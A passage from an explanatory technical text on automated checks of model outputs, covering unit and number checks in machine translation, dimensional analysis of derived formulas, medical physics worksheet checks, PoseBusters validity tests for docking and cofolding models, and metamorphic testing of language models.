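A general quality score could not replace the check. COMET-QE, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, scored a million translations that included 100 confirmed unit errors. Only 3 of the 100 were among the worst-scoring tenth, compared with about 10 expected from random ordering. In one example, a translation that told children to stay six metres apart scored higher (8.73) than the corrected version (6.00).

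The comparison is biased towards the unit check, because all 100 errors were ones the check had already found. COMET-QE may well catch errors that the check misses, and newer scoring models may do better on units.

### Numbers in newer translation models

Language models have largely replaced the systems that Raunak and colleagues tested. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested nine openly available models on Chinese and English business text. Large amounts were the hardest category. Chinese has a word for ten thousand and another for a hundred million, so a model has to move the decimal point when it translates "billion". On average, the models got 82% of these amounts right when translating into Chinese and 78% into English, compared with about 99% for ordinary decimals. The best model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, averaged 97% into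 Chinese and 96% into English across all ten categories.

A program can check such amounts by converting both versions to digits. Tang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the matching amounts and ordinary code to convert and compare them, then replaced the wrong ones. For the three weak models they tried, this worked better than explaining the conversion in the prompt or asking for a step-by-step translation.

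But a translation can get every number right and still attach one to the wrong thing. One model turned "five out of six unsafe signals" into six out of five. The researchers tried Google Translate on a single sentence from a company report. It got all four amounts right but left out the words "net profit", so the English said that revenue had exceeded $100 billion, "reaching $50 million". A check that compares only the amounts would pass both translations.

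Commas and full stops, which caused false alarms on receipts, can also hide errors in translations. The number 123.456 is a little over 123 in English but more than 123,000 in German. If a model copies the number unchanged, the translation is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A check that deletes all separators would compare 123456 with 123456 and pass the translation. The check has to read each number by the rules of the language it is written in.

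*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five models on this problem, all small enough to run on a home computer. Each answer could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% on numbers translated into German and 88% into English, while the worst scored 22% into German. These results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform, because those models are far larger.

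Kaye also tried to repair the numbers automatically, using ordinary code to extract each number, convert it and put it back into the sentence. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the score on numbers translated into German from 92% to 49%. Tang and colleagues probably had more success because they replaced only the amounts that failed the comparison. Code that is accurate enough to flag errors may not be accurate enough to correct them, so it is usually safer to alert a person or ask the model to try again.

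When a translation is supposed to convert units, the engineer can convert both quantities to the same unit and allow a small difference. For example, ten miles are 16.09 kilometres, so "16 km" is 0.6% off.

A tolerance alone cannot always separate acceptable rounding from a conversion error. "Six feet" may reasonably become "two metres", which is 9% too long. The WMT21 winner translated a free kick from 30 yards out as one from 30 metres, which is too long by the same proportion because six feet is two yards. No tolerance can therefore accept the first and reject the second. A separate rule can tell them apart by raising an alarm whenever the unit changes and the number stays the same.

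### Dimensional analysis as an algorithm

When a model derives a formula, there is no source text to compare it with, but the formula's physical dimensions must still be consistent. A dimension is the kind of quantity being measured, such as length or time, and a unit is the scale used to measure it, such as metres or hours.

Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, describe how a program can represent each dimension as a list of exponents. The full list has seven entries, one for each base quantity in the international system of units. Mechanics needs only three:

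| Quantity | Unit | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | m/s | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | joule | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Pressure | pascal | 1 | −1 | −2 |

When a formula multiplies two quantities, the program adds their exponents, and when it divides, the program subtracts them. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its exponents by that power. The formula may add or compare two quantities only if they have the same exponents. For pure numbers such as 2 or π, every exponent is zero.

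Suppose a model has to give the stopping distance of a car with speed v, driver reaction time t and braking deceleration a. The correct formula is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

In the first term, speed times time gives (0, 1, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0), which is a length. In the second, speed squared divided by acceleration gives (0, 2, −2) − (0, 1, −2) = (0, 1, 0), also a length. The two terms can be added, and the formula passes.

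If the model omits the square and writes v / (2a), the second term becomes (0, 1, −1) − (0, 1, −2) = (0, 0, 1), which is a time. The check flags the formula because it adds a length to a time. The check doesn't catch a formula that omits only the 2, because both terms are still lengths.

The code is short:

```python
# exponents of mass, length and time
SPEED, ACCEL, TIME = (0, 1, -1), (0, 1, -2), (0, 0, 1)

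def times(a, b):
    return tuple(x + y for x, y in zip(a, b))

def over(a, b):
    return tuple(x - y for x, y in zip(a, b))

def plus(a, b):
    if a != b:
        raise ValueError("different dimensions")
    return a

reaction = times(SPEED, TIME)
plus(reaction, over(times(SPEED, SPEED), ACCEL))  # passes: both lengths
plus(reaction, over(SPEED, ACCEL))                # alarm: length plus time
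```

A dimension check can also test exponents, which must be pure numbers. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, give the example of an object falling through a thick fluid. Its speed depends on e raised to the power −t/τ, where t is time and τ is the mass m divided by a drag coefficient k measured in kilograms per second. The ratio m/k is in seconds, so t/τ is a pure number. If a model used k/m for τ instead, the exponent would be in seconds squared and the check would fail.

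A dimensional check has to work from the formula. A model asked for a distance will nearly always write "metres" after its answer, however it got the number, so checking only the final unit catches very few errors. The program also needs the dimension of every symbol, preferably from the problem statement or a fixed table, because a model that supplies the dimensions could repeat the mistake it made in the formula.

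### How many wrong formulas pass

A dimension check can't detect a wrong numerical factor, such as the forgotten 2. Hofmann and colleagues point out that for the period of a pendulum of length l, any formula of the form a√(l/g) has the right dimensions, whatever the number a, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The correct value of a is 2π.

A dimensional check can leave much more than one number undetermined. Under the Buckingham Pi theorem, the amount left undetermined depends on how many independent dimensionless combinations can be formed from the quantities involved. This count equals the number of quantities minus the rank of the matrix whose columns list each quantity's dimensional exponents. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns.

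Habera and Zilian apply this to the drag force F on a sphere of diameter D moving at speed v through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ. There are five quantities and the rank is 3, so two dimensionless combinations remain. One is F/(ρv²D²), and the other is the Reynolds number, ρvD/μ. Every formula of this form therefore passes:

F = ρv²D² × f(ρvD/μ)

Here f can be any function. Dimensions alone can't determine it, so somebody has to measure it or derive it from a fuller theory.

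*AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) uses a language model to plan this kind of analysis and a table of 247 physical quantities to check the dimensions. The system then needs data to choose between the formulas that pass. For a generator in which a conducting fluid flows through a magnetic field, there were two possible combinations of six quantities. Data from 483 simulations showed that one combination was enough and that the magnetic field hardly mattered within the range tested.

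### Dimensions, conversions and magnitudes

People often use "checking the units" to mean any of three checks: whether the dimensions agree, whether the model converted between units correctly, or whether the size of the answer is plausible.

A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s), with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², has a correct stopping distance of 45 metres. Suppose an engineer accepts any distance between 10 and 200 metres as plausible.

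| Mistake | Answer | Dimensions | Conversion | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed not squared | 21 m | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| 72 km/h used as 72 m/s | 396 m | Pass | Alarm | Alarm |
| Factor of 2 left out | 70 m | Pass | Pass | Pass |

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a unit conversion error. Habera and Zilian use the case to argue for handling units in software. One program gave its output in pound-force seconds, and another treated it as newton seconds. Both units have the same dimension, so a check on dimensions alone would have missed the error, even though the numbers were wrong by a factor of about 4.4. To catch it, the software would have had to record the unit along with each number.

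Existing software libraries, such as Pint for Python, can check units and dimensions. They can't always distinguish quantities that have the same dimensions. Energy and torque, for example, can both be expressed in newton-metres. The gray and the sievert, both units of radiation dose, are each equal to one joule per kilogram but measure different things. An engineer who needs to distinguish such quantities has to add a rule.

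Most of the practical difficulty is in reading the model's answer. Nusrat (2026) used Pint to grade answers to medical physics calculations in *MedPhysBench*. Early versions of the grading program misread answers such as "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" stands for the material, aluminium. At runtime, such a misreading would cause a false alarm. After Nusrat fixed these problems, the program accepted the right value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 tests and rejected incompatible units in all 8,234.

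### How many calculation errors the checks could find

MedPhysBench also gives a rough idea of how much these checks could catch. It includes calculations that hospital physicists do by hand, such as setting the dose from a radiotherapy machine. In one task, a model checks a colleague's worksheet, which shows the formula, numbers and result for each step. Half of the 300 worksheets contain one planted error.

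| Kind of error | Number | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or quantity | 58 | Distance used instead of distance squared | Dimensions, in a few cases |
| Omitted factor | 44 | Filter in the beam ignored | Magnitude, if the effect is large |
| Arithmetic slip | 34 | Two digits swapped | Recalculating the step |
| Unit slip | 14 | Days used as hours | Conversion |

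The easiest check is to recalculate each step from the numbers shown. It would find the 34 arithmetic slips, or 23% of the errors. If a conversion check also found all 14 unit slips, the total would rise to 48, or 32%. Finding all 14 is probably optimistic, since the check only works when the units are written clearly enough for a program to read.

Checking dimensions would add very little, because the omitted factors that Nusrat lists all appear to be pure numbers, and leaving one out doesn't change the dimensions. These factors include the share of a drug that an organ takes up, the share of time that a room is occupied, and the effect of a metal wedge on the beam. The check would catch the omission of a factor that has dimensions, such as the dose-rate constant used for implanted radioactive sources, but the benchmark has no worksheets for that calculation.

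The wrong formulas mostly have the right dimensions too. One adds two half-lives when it should divide their product by their sum, but either way the result is a time. Another uses the dose for the whole course of treatment instead of the dose for one session. The unit slips also seem to keep the same dimensions. In one, the worksheet divides two temperatures without first converting them from Celsius to kelvin. For a room at 24.1 °C and a reference of 22 °C, this gives a ratio of 1.095 instead of 1.007, but both are pure numbers.

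The clearest exception is the calculation of a shielding wall, where one planted error uses distance instead of distance squared. A program may or may not detect this, depending on how the engineer records the machine's output. Physicists give the output as a dose per week "at 1 m", which implies a factor of distance squared. If the program stores it as a plain dose per week, it will flag the correct formula as wrong. Only 30 of the 150 planted errors were in shielding calculations, and Nusrat lists ten kinds of mistake for them, so probably only a few errors were of this kind.

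In mechanics or electricity, where more of the factors have dimensions, the check would probably find a larger share.

Nusrat tested a magnitude check. For each type of calculation, the check flagged any result outside the range that contained the middle 95% of correct answers. It found 37% of the planted errors and falsely flagged 5% of the correct results. Recalculating must catch some of the same errors, so the two detection rates can't be added together.

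At a base rate of 1%, which is closer to hospital practice, only about 7% of the magnitude check's alarms would be for real errors. Recalculating the arithmetic should cause almost no false alarms if the program allows for rounding.

These figures depend on the mix of errors that Nusrat planted, and models may make a different mix. Every planted error had to move the final result outside the accepted tolerance, which is usually 1%, and 55% of them changed it by more than 20%. Smaller errors would be harder for a magnitude check to find.

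One of the public examples passes every check but gives the wrong answer. The worksheet calculates how many monitor units, the measure of a radiotherapy machine's output, will deliver the prescribed dose. Its last step divides 180.0 by 0.5678 to get 317.0, but the worksheet has left out a correction for the distance between the patient and the radiation source. The right answer is 307.7, so the patient would receive 3% too much radiation. The checks miss the error because the arithmetic is correct, the missing correction is a pure number and doesn't change the units, and 317 is an ordinary value.

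The strongest language models did much better as checkers. Five of the twelve that Nusrat tested found at least 96.7% of the planted errors and flagged no more than 4% of the correct calculations. One of the five, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost less than half a cent per question.

However, a model can make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In a follow-up test with 20 cases of the missing distance correction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it saw only a colleague's final result, it accepted all 20 wrong answers and rejected 19 of the 20 right ones. For a routine calculation with a known formula, it is safer to write the whole formula in ordinary code, as Nusrat did to produce the reference answers. The weaker checks are for calculations that nobody has programmed in advance.

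Recalculating the arithmetic is worthwhile even for the best models. The four strongest got at least 99.3% of the calculations right, and Nusrat found only five real errors in their answers. Three were misplaced decimal points, such as 0.07499 instead of 0.7499. A program that repeated the multiplication would have caught those three, but a dimensional check would have missed all five errors.

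## Checking the physical validity of generated molecules

Physics tightly constrains the shape of a molecule. Two atoms can't occupy the same space, and bonds between the same two kinds of atom have nearly the same length. A program can check any structure a model generates against these rules.

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. Docking programs predict where a small molecule, the ligand, sits in the protein and what shape it takes there. This predicted position and shape is called a pose. Chemists use poses to decide which molecules are worth making.

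Researchers usually score a pose by its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between the predicted atoms and their positions in an experimentally solved structure. By convention, they consider a pose accurate if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* that a program can check physical validity at runtime but cannot calculate the RMSD, which requires the experimental structure. The validity check needs only the predicted coordinates, the identity of the molecule and standard tables of atomic sizes.

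### The PoseBusters tests

The best-known set of such tests comes from Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*. It has three groups, covering the ligand's chemistry, its shape, and its fit with the surrounding molecules. These are some of the tests:

| Group | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Formula, bonds and handedness | Same as in the molecule supplied |
| Shape | Bond lengths and angles | No more than 25% outside the expected range |
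| Shape | Flatness of aromatic rings | Every atom within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Shape | Energy | At most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule |
| Fit | Distance to protein atoms | More than 0.75 times the sum of the two atoms' radii |
| Fit | Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |

The chemistry tests are conservation checks, and they are hard constraints. Docking moves a molecule without changing what it is, so its atoms, bonds and handedness must stay the same. Handedness matters because some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and a drug that fits a protein in one form may not fit in the other.

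As with the ledger, the program has to ignore harmless differences before it compares the two versions. Docking software sometimes adds or removes hydrogen atoms, which changes the molecule's charge. Buttenschoen and colleagues therefore neutralise the charges where possible, then convert both molecules to InChI, a standard text code for chemical structures, and compare the codes.

The tests of fit treat each atom as a ball. A carbon atom has a radius of about 1.7 Å (its van der Waals radius, which determines how close it normally gets to atoms it isn't bonded to). Two carbon atoms, one in the ligand and one in the protein, must therefore be more than 0.75 × (1.7 + 1.7) = 2.55 Å apart. If they are closer, they clash. The code is short:

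```python
from math import dist

def check_clash(ligand, protein, limit=0.75):
    # each atom is (position, radius), in angstroms
    if not ligand or not protein:
        return "not applicable"
    for p, r in ligand:
        for q, s in protein:
            if dist(p, q) <= limit * (r + s):
                return "alarm"
    return "pass"
```

### Limits that real structures pass

The shape and fit tests are soft constraints. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose the limits so that almost all experimentally solved structures would pass. They used two collections of protein-ligand complexes, the Astex Diverse set of 85 and their own benchmark of 308. At the 25% tolerance for bond lengths and angles, only one ligand across both sets failed, and it was from Astex.

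An earlier study set the energy limit at 7 times the average. About 95% of experimentally solved ligands pass that limit, so using it as an alarm would wrongly flag about one good structure in twenty. Buttenschoen and colleagues raised the limit to 100 times the average, which rejected only one structure from each collection.

Experimental structures can also contain clashes. Buttenschoen and colleagues report them in 81 of 305 high-quality complexes from an earlier selection. A rule that forbade all overlap would have rejected many of these complexes, so the test has to tolerate some overlap.

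Such generous limits lower recall. A single bond between carbon atoms passes at any length from roughly 1.2 to 1.9 Å. Since 1.2 Å is the normal length of a triple bond, a pose can pass with a chemically implausible bond. The low false alarm rate is also slightly optimistic, because it was measured on the structures used to set the limits.

### How the tests changed a ranking

Buttenschoen and colleagues ran seven docking methods on the two collections. DeepDock, DiffDock, EquiBind, TankBind and Uni-Mol use deep learning. Gold and AutoDock Vina are older programs that search for a good fit using hand-written rules. The developers of all five learned methods had claimed, based entirely on RMSD, that their methods beat the standard programs.

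The table gives results on the Astex set for the five methods with the most accurate poses.

| Method | Type | Accurate | Accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Learned | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Learned | 59% | 6% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Learned | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock fell from first place to third, and TankBind lost nine tenths of its successes. The classical methods lost very few because they already follow many of the rules. They change the ligand's shape only by turning its rotatable bonds, which keeps the bond lengths fixed, and their scoring functions penalise clashes.

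Each learned method had a typical fault. TankBind often got the ligand's handedness or a similar feature wrong, Uni-Mol produced bonds of impossible length, and EquiBind placed the ligand so that it overlapped the protein.

The second collection was harder, since it contained only complexes released from 2021 onwards, which none of the learned methods had seen in training. AutoDock Vina produced accurate and valid poses for about 58% of these, Gold for about 55%, and DiffDock, the best learned method, for 12%. On this collection, the classical methods were more accurate even when validity was ignored. The learned methods therefore had two separate weaknesses, invalid poses and poor accuracy on unseen complexes, and the validity tests detected only the first.

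The researchers then tried to repair the invalid poses by energy minimisation, which gradually shifts the ligand's atoms to lower its calculated energy while the protein stays fixed. This made many more of the learned methods' poses valid. In one Uni-Mol pose, minimisation flattened the rings, shortened a bond and reduced the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock still performed worse than both classical methods.

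### Building the tests into the model

Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, which is called cofolding. They start from random atom positions and remove the noise in small steps, typically 200. Training them on known structures doesn't strictly prevent them from generating impossible ones. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 3 produced no valid structure in five attempts for 26% of the targets from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest held in 2022.

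Developers have responded by making the rules part of the generation process, in three main ways.

Steering generates several candidates at once and calculates a penalty for each one's violations. It favours the candidates with low penalties and nudges their atoms to lower the penalty further. Steering was introduced in Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, which is an open system similar to AlphaFold 3.

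Projection moves the atoms to the nearest arrangement that obeys the rules. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection*, write this as an optimisation problem. If x̂ is the list of predicted coordinates, the program looks for the x that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖², subject to C(x) = 0

where C measures the violations. For two atoms with radii r and s at a distance d, the violation is max(0.725(r + s) − d, 0). Two carbon atoms should therefore be at least 2.47 Å apart. If the model has placed them 2.07 Å apart, the program pushes each one outwards by about 0.2 Å.

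That push may create a new clash with a neighbour, so the program works through all the constraints one at a time and repeats the pass 20 times. One complex of 7,082 atoms had about 13 million constraints, but each involves only a few atoms, so the program runs quickly. On one benchmark, the atoms moved only 0.19 Å on average.

The third approach uses physical validity as a reward. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps*, Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can jump from a half-finished structure to an estimate of the finished one. Their search program scores the estimate for clashes and distorted bonds, adjusts the atoms to improve the score, adds noise again and continues. It uses most of its computing time on the candidates that score best.

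### Validity rose and accuracy barely moved

Chen and colleagues compared several systems on the CASP15 targets. They measured accuracy by LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby atoms match the experimental structure. "Physical validity" is the share of predictions that passed every check on the Boltz developers' list, which overlaps with PoseBusters but isn't identical.

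| System | Rules enforced? | Complex LDDT | Physical validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | No | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Boltz-1 | No | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Boltz-1 with steering | Yes | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Boltz-2 | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' model | Yes | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Boltz-2's perfect score comes from steering, so comparing the first and fourth rows doesn't show that it has learned more physics than AlphaFold 3. When Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues ran Boltz-2 without steering, only 70% of the CASP15 targets had a valid structure among five attempts. The two Boltz-1 rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same underlying model. Steering raised validity from 0.65 to 1.00 and left accuracy at 0.64.

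Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found the same on a larger scale with their own form of projection. On 541 complexes, the projection raised the share of Boltz-2 targets with a valid structure from 61% to 100%, while the LDDT stayed at 0.831 and the share of ligands within 2 Å stayed at 61.9%.

The program makes small corrections during the last 40 of the 200 steps, while the model can still adapt the rest of the structure. On 134 difficult targets, this made every structure valid, whereas a single correction after the model had finished made only 22% valid. Repeating the correction after the last step raised that to 90%, but LDDT fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

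This form of projection added at most 3.5% to the running time, whereas steering took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the plain model and ran out of memory on nine large complexes.

A score of 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the program enforces the same kinds of rule that the researchers test. They acknowledge this, and note that their checks don't cover twisted bonds, the protein's backbone or the placement of hydrogen atoms. To see whether the corrections had shifted errors to other properties, they also looked at some that the projection doesn't target, such as how tightly the atoms pack together, and found almost no change.

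### What a valid structure is good for

Chen and colleagues argue that fixing physical errors is useful even when accuracy doesn't improve, because these errors make a structure harder for experts to assess and can disrupt later calculations. For instance, a molecular dynamics program simulates how atoms move under the forces between them. Two overlapping atoms repel each other so strongly that the simulation may fail.

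*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that support the reply. The report describes a cofolding model from the company Genesis Molecular AI and compares it with others on 702 recent complexes from a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. For a single randomly chosen pose, the results included:

| Model | Accurate | Accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | 70.8% | 39.9% |
| Boltz-1x (with steering) | 71.7% | 69.9% |
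| AlphaFold 3 | 77.6% | 61.1% |
| Pearl | 79.0% | 67.9% |

Steering adds about one percentage point for a chemist who only wants to know where the ligand sits, but 30 points for one who needs a structure good enough to use in further calculations.

The same figures show why an invalid pose is often worth repairing. Of Boltz-1's accurate poses, 44% failed the validity tests. Most of these poses presumably did have faulty geometry, but discarding every flagged pose would have lost many correctly placed ligands.

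Requiring validity lowers Pearl's success rate by 11 percentage points for a single pose, as the table shows. On 111 unpublished structures from the company's own drug projects, the drop was 23 points, from 63.2% to 40.2%. Dobles and colleagues emphasise a smaller drop of 0.7 points, from 85.9% to 85.2%, which counts a success if any of five poses meets the standard.

The best-of-five figure also overstates what a user could achieve at runtime. A user can easily generate five poses and discard the invalid ones, but choosing an accurate pose from the rest is much harder. For every model tested in the Runs N' Poses comparison, the pose with the highest confidence was no more likely to be accurate than a random one.

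### Valid poses in the wrong place

A model that has learned to avoid clashes can still put the ligand in the wrong pocket. Scarpellini and colleagues report validity and success rates for single poses on 196 of the newer Runs N' Poses complexes. For Boltz-1x, 93.7% of the poses were valid but only 62.2% were both valid and accurate, so about a third of the valid poses were misplaced. AlphaFold 3 had a much lower validity rate, 66.3%, but only about a fifth of its valid poses were misplaced. Validity seems to be weaker evidence of correct placement when the system has been optimised for validity, though these are different models and the sample is small.

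Steering can even make the placement worse, as it did for two proteins that Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues describe. For one of them, the best of five unsteered Boltz-2 poses had an RMSD of 1.37 Å. With steering, all five poses put the ligand's tail outside its channel, and the best RMSD was 11.16 Å. The steered poses were physically valid and agreed closely with each other, so comparing them would have made them look more trustworthy. Two cases don't show how often this happens, and the average results suggest it's uncommon.

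Memorisation probably causes many of the misplaced ligands. Buttenschoen and colleagues grouped their 308 complexes by how closely the protein resembled those in the training data. For the least similar proteins, the five learned methods produced almost no poses that were both valid and accurate. The classical methods did about as well on unfamiliar proteins as on familiar ones.

Dobles and colleagues examined individual failures of newer models and found signs of the same problem. Both Pearl and Boltz-2 placed one inhibitor of a coronavirus enzyme in a part of the pocket that other inhibitors had occupied in the training data. Neither model's training data included a ligand in the correct part. In another case, Boltz-2 put a ring and a phosphate tail in the wrong places even though its training data included an example of the right arrangement.

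The PoseBusters tests don't show whether a model's predicted ligand position is based on interactions with the protein or copied from a similar protein. The pose passes either way if its bonds are normal and nothing overlaps. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs an experimental structure or has to change the protein and see whether the prediction changes too.

Some poses are physically valid and meet the RMSD limit for accuracy but are still of little use. Dobles and colleagues show a predicted pose of inosine with an RMSD of 1.54 Å, well under the limit, that sits slightly to one side of the true position and misses all the key contacts with the protein. They recommend a stricter limit of 1 Å. Pearl's single poses were valid and met this stricter limit for 55% of the Runs N' Poses complexes.

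### False alarms and vacuous passes

Many proteins hold a metal ion that attracts certain atoms of the ligand and keeps them unusually close. Scarpellini and colleagues report that some PoseBusters checks flag this normal contact as a clash because they use the radius of a neutral metal atom, which is larger than an ion that has lost electrons. The 2023 paper specifies smaller radii for distances between the ligand and inorganic cofactors, including metal ions, which should prevent many of these false alarms. Scarpellini and colleagues don't say how many remained.

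A false alarm of this kind does more harm when a search program uses the check as a penalty. A chemist can recognise the metal and ignore the alarm, but the penalty pushes the program to move the atoms apart, which may break a correct contact.

Other false alarms came from faulty code. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found a bug in the Boltz developers' test for flatness, and the bug had made published validity scores too low. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires knowing which version of the test each paper used.

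A ligand can also easily pass the 2023 paper's tests of fit without fitting the protein. The tests set only minimum distances, so a ligand far from the protein would pass them all. The version of the software that Dobles and colleagues used also sets a maximum distance, which such a ligand would exceed.

Four of the PoseBusters tests check that the ligand doesn't collide with cofactors, the metal ions and small helper molecules that sit in a protein alongside it. The program reads the cofactors from the same file as the protein. If someone has removed them while cleaning up that file, the four tests have nothing to compare the ligand with, and it would pass them even if it lay directly on top of where a zinc ion should be.

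This could affect many targets, since about 45% of the complexes in the PoseBusters benchmark have a cofactor within 4 Å of the ligand. As with action items that have no owner, the tests should return "not applicable" when the file contains no cofactors. If a protein is known to need a metal ion, a missing ion should trigger an alert before anyone looks at the pose.

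## Metamorphic testing: comparing answers to related inputs

In metamorphic testing, a tester gives a model two or more related inputs and checks whether the answers are related in the way they should be. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any of the inputs. Examples include changing a protein to see whether the predicted pose changes with it, and making round-trip edits to a document.

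Metamorphic testing needs at least one more call to the model than an invariant check does, but it also works for tasks where a single answer has almost no guaranteed properties to check. For example, a reply to "What is the capital of Chile?" has no total or speech rate to check, but the model should name the same city in response to a reworded question.

### An exact relation and a loose one

Testers call the original input the source input and the altered one the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation has two parts. The input relation Rᵢ is the connection between the inputs, and the output relation Rₒ is the connection that must then hold between the answers. For a model f and two inputs:

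Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The test raises an alarm when the input relation holds and the output relation doesn't.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives x² = (−x)² as an example of an exact relation. If a program for squaring numbers returns 144 for 12 and 141 for −12, at least one answer is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

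A looser relation is that a paraphrase should not change the answer. Cho and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with natural language inference, a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it, or neither ("neutral"). In one case, the text didn't establish whether a man was performing, because he could have been playing at home, and GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral". After a paraphrase, it answered "entailment".

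In code, both tests look the same:

```python
def check_pair(model, question, alter, match):
    source = model(question)
    follow_up = model(alter(question))
    return "pass" if match(source, follow_up) else "alarm"
```

For squares, `alter` changes the sign of a number and `match` checks whether two numbers are equal. A computer can do both exactly. If both squares are right, they are equal, so the test can't raise an alarm.

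For paraphrases, either function can go wrong. `alter` may change the meaning of the question, so that two different answers are both right. `match` checks whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it may reject a pair that does. The paraphrase relation is therefore a soft constraint, and only soft constraints can raise an alarm when the model has made no mistake.

### 560,000 tests on three models

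Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks. They collected 191 relations for 24 tasks from these papers and built a tool, LLMORPH, that runs 36 of the relations. The most common requirement is that the answer stays the same.

The study covered GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 (an open model based on Mixtral) on four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, rating how positive a text is (sentiment analysis), and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text (relation extraction). It used 1,000 inputs for each task and included about 560,000 tests in total. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably violate fewer relations.

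On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations:

| Change to the input | Expected answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 10% |
| Unrelated sentence added at the end | The same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | The same | 17% |
| Nouns and adjectives put in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% |
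| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child | The opposite relationship | 80% |

The first row is a baseline in which the model received the same input twice, and its two answers didn't match in 10% of the tests. Adding an unrelated sentence raised the mismatch rate by only one percentage point. Many of the violations in the other rows may therefore have little to do with the alteration.

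The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They sampled about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore be higher or lower.

Most of the false alarms came from alterations that changed the input too little when the relation required a different answer, or too much when it required the same one. For example, a step meant to add a spelling mistake turned the question about Chile into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a model that can't answer that has not really failed.

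Comparing the answers caused many of the other false positives. For free text, Cho and colleagues used a small neural network that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They counted answers as equivalent above a score of 0.8 and as different below 0.4. The network often failed to match two replies that both meant "unknown", which accounted for 31% of the false positives in question answering. In relation extraction, 24% of false positives came from pairs of answers that were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles I and Charles II. Natural language inference didn't have this problem because it allows only three answers, which ordinary code can compare.

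Repeating a failed test does not help separate real faults from false ones. When the researchers ran the failed tests until each had ten results, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false ones had failed all ten times. The rate was 46% for violations caused by a bad alteration, because the same faulty question goes into the model on every run and tends to produce a violation even when the model is not at fault.

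Cho and colleagues also compiled the false-positive rates from 15 earlier studies of language software:

| Task | Studies | Lowest rate reported | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Finding names in text | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% | 8% |

These rates are shares of the alarms, or 1 minus the precision, and nobody can calculate false alarm rates from them.

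On the same scale, LLMORPH's rate is 38%. Cho and colleagues call this comparable with the earlier results, which slightly overstates the similarity, since only 4 of the 15 studies had any result that high. Part of the difference may be because nearly all the earlier studies dealt with a single task, whereas LLMORPH ran some relations on tasks they weren't designed for.

### The same tests as a live monitor

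An operator wants to know whether the answer that a user is about to read is wrong. That is the source answer. The four datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could count how often the source answer was right when the test raised an alarm and when it didn't. These are their averages, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| | Source answer is wrong | Source answer is right |
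|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 10% | 11% |
| Test passes | 27% | 53% |

Treated as a monitor of the source answer, the test has these results:

recall = 10 / (10 + 27) = 27%

false alarm rate = 11 / (11 + 53) = 17%

precision = 10 / (10 + 11) = 48%

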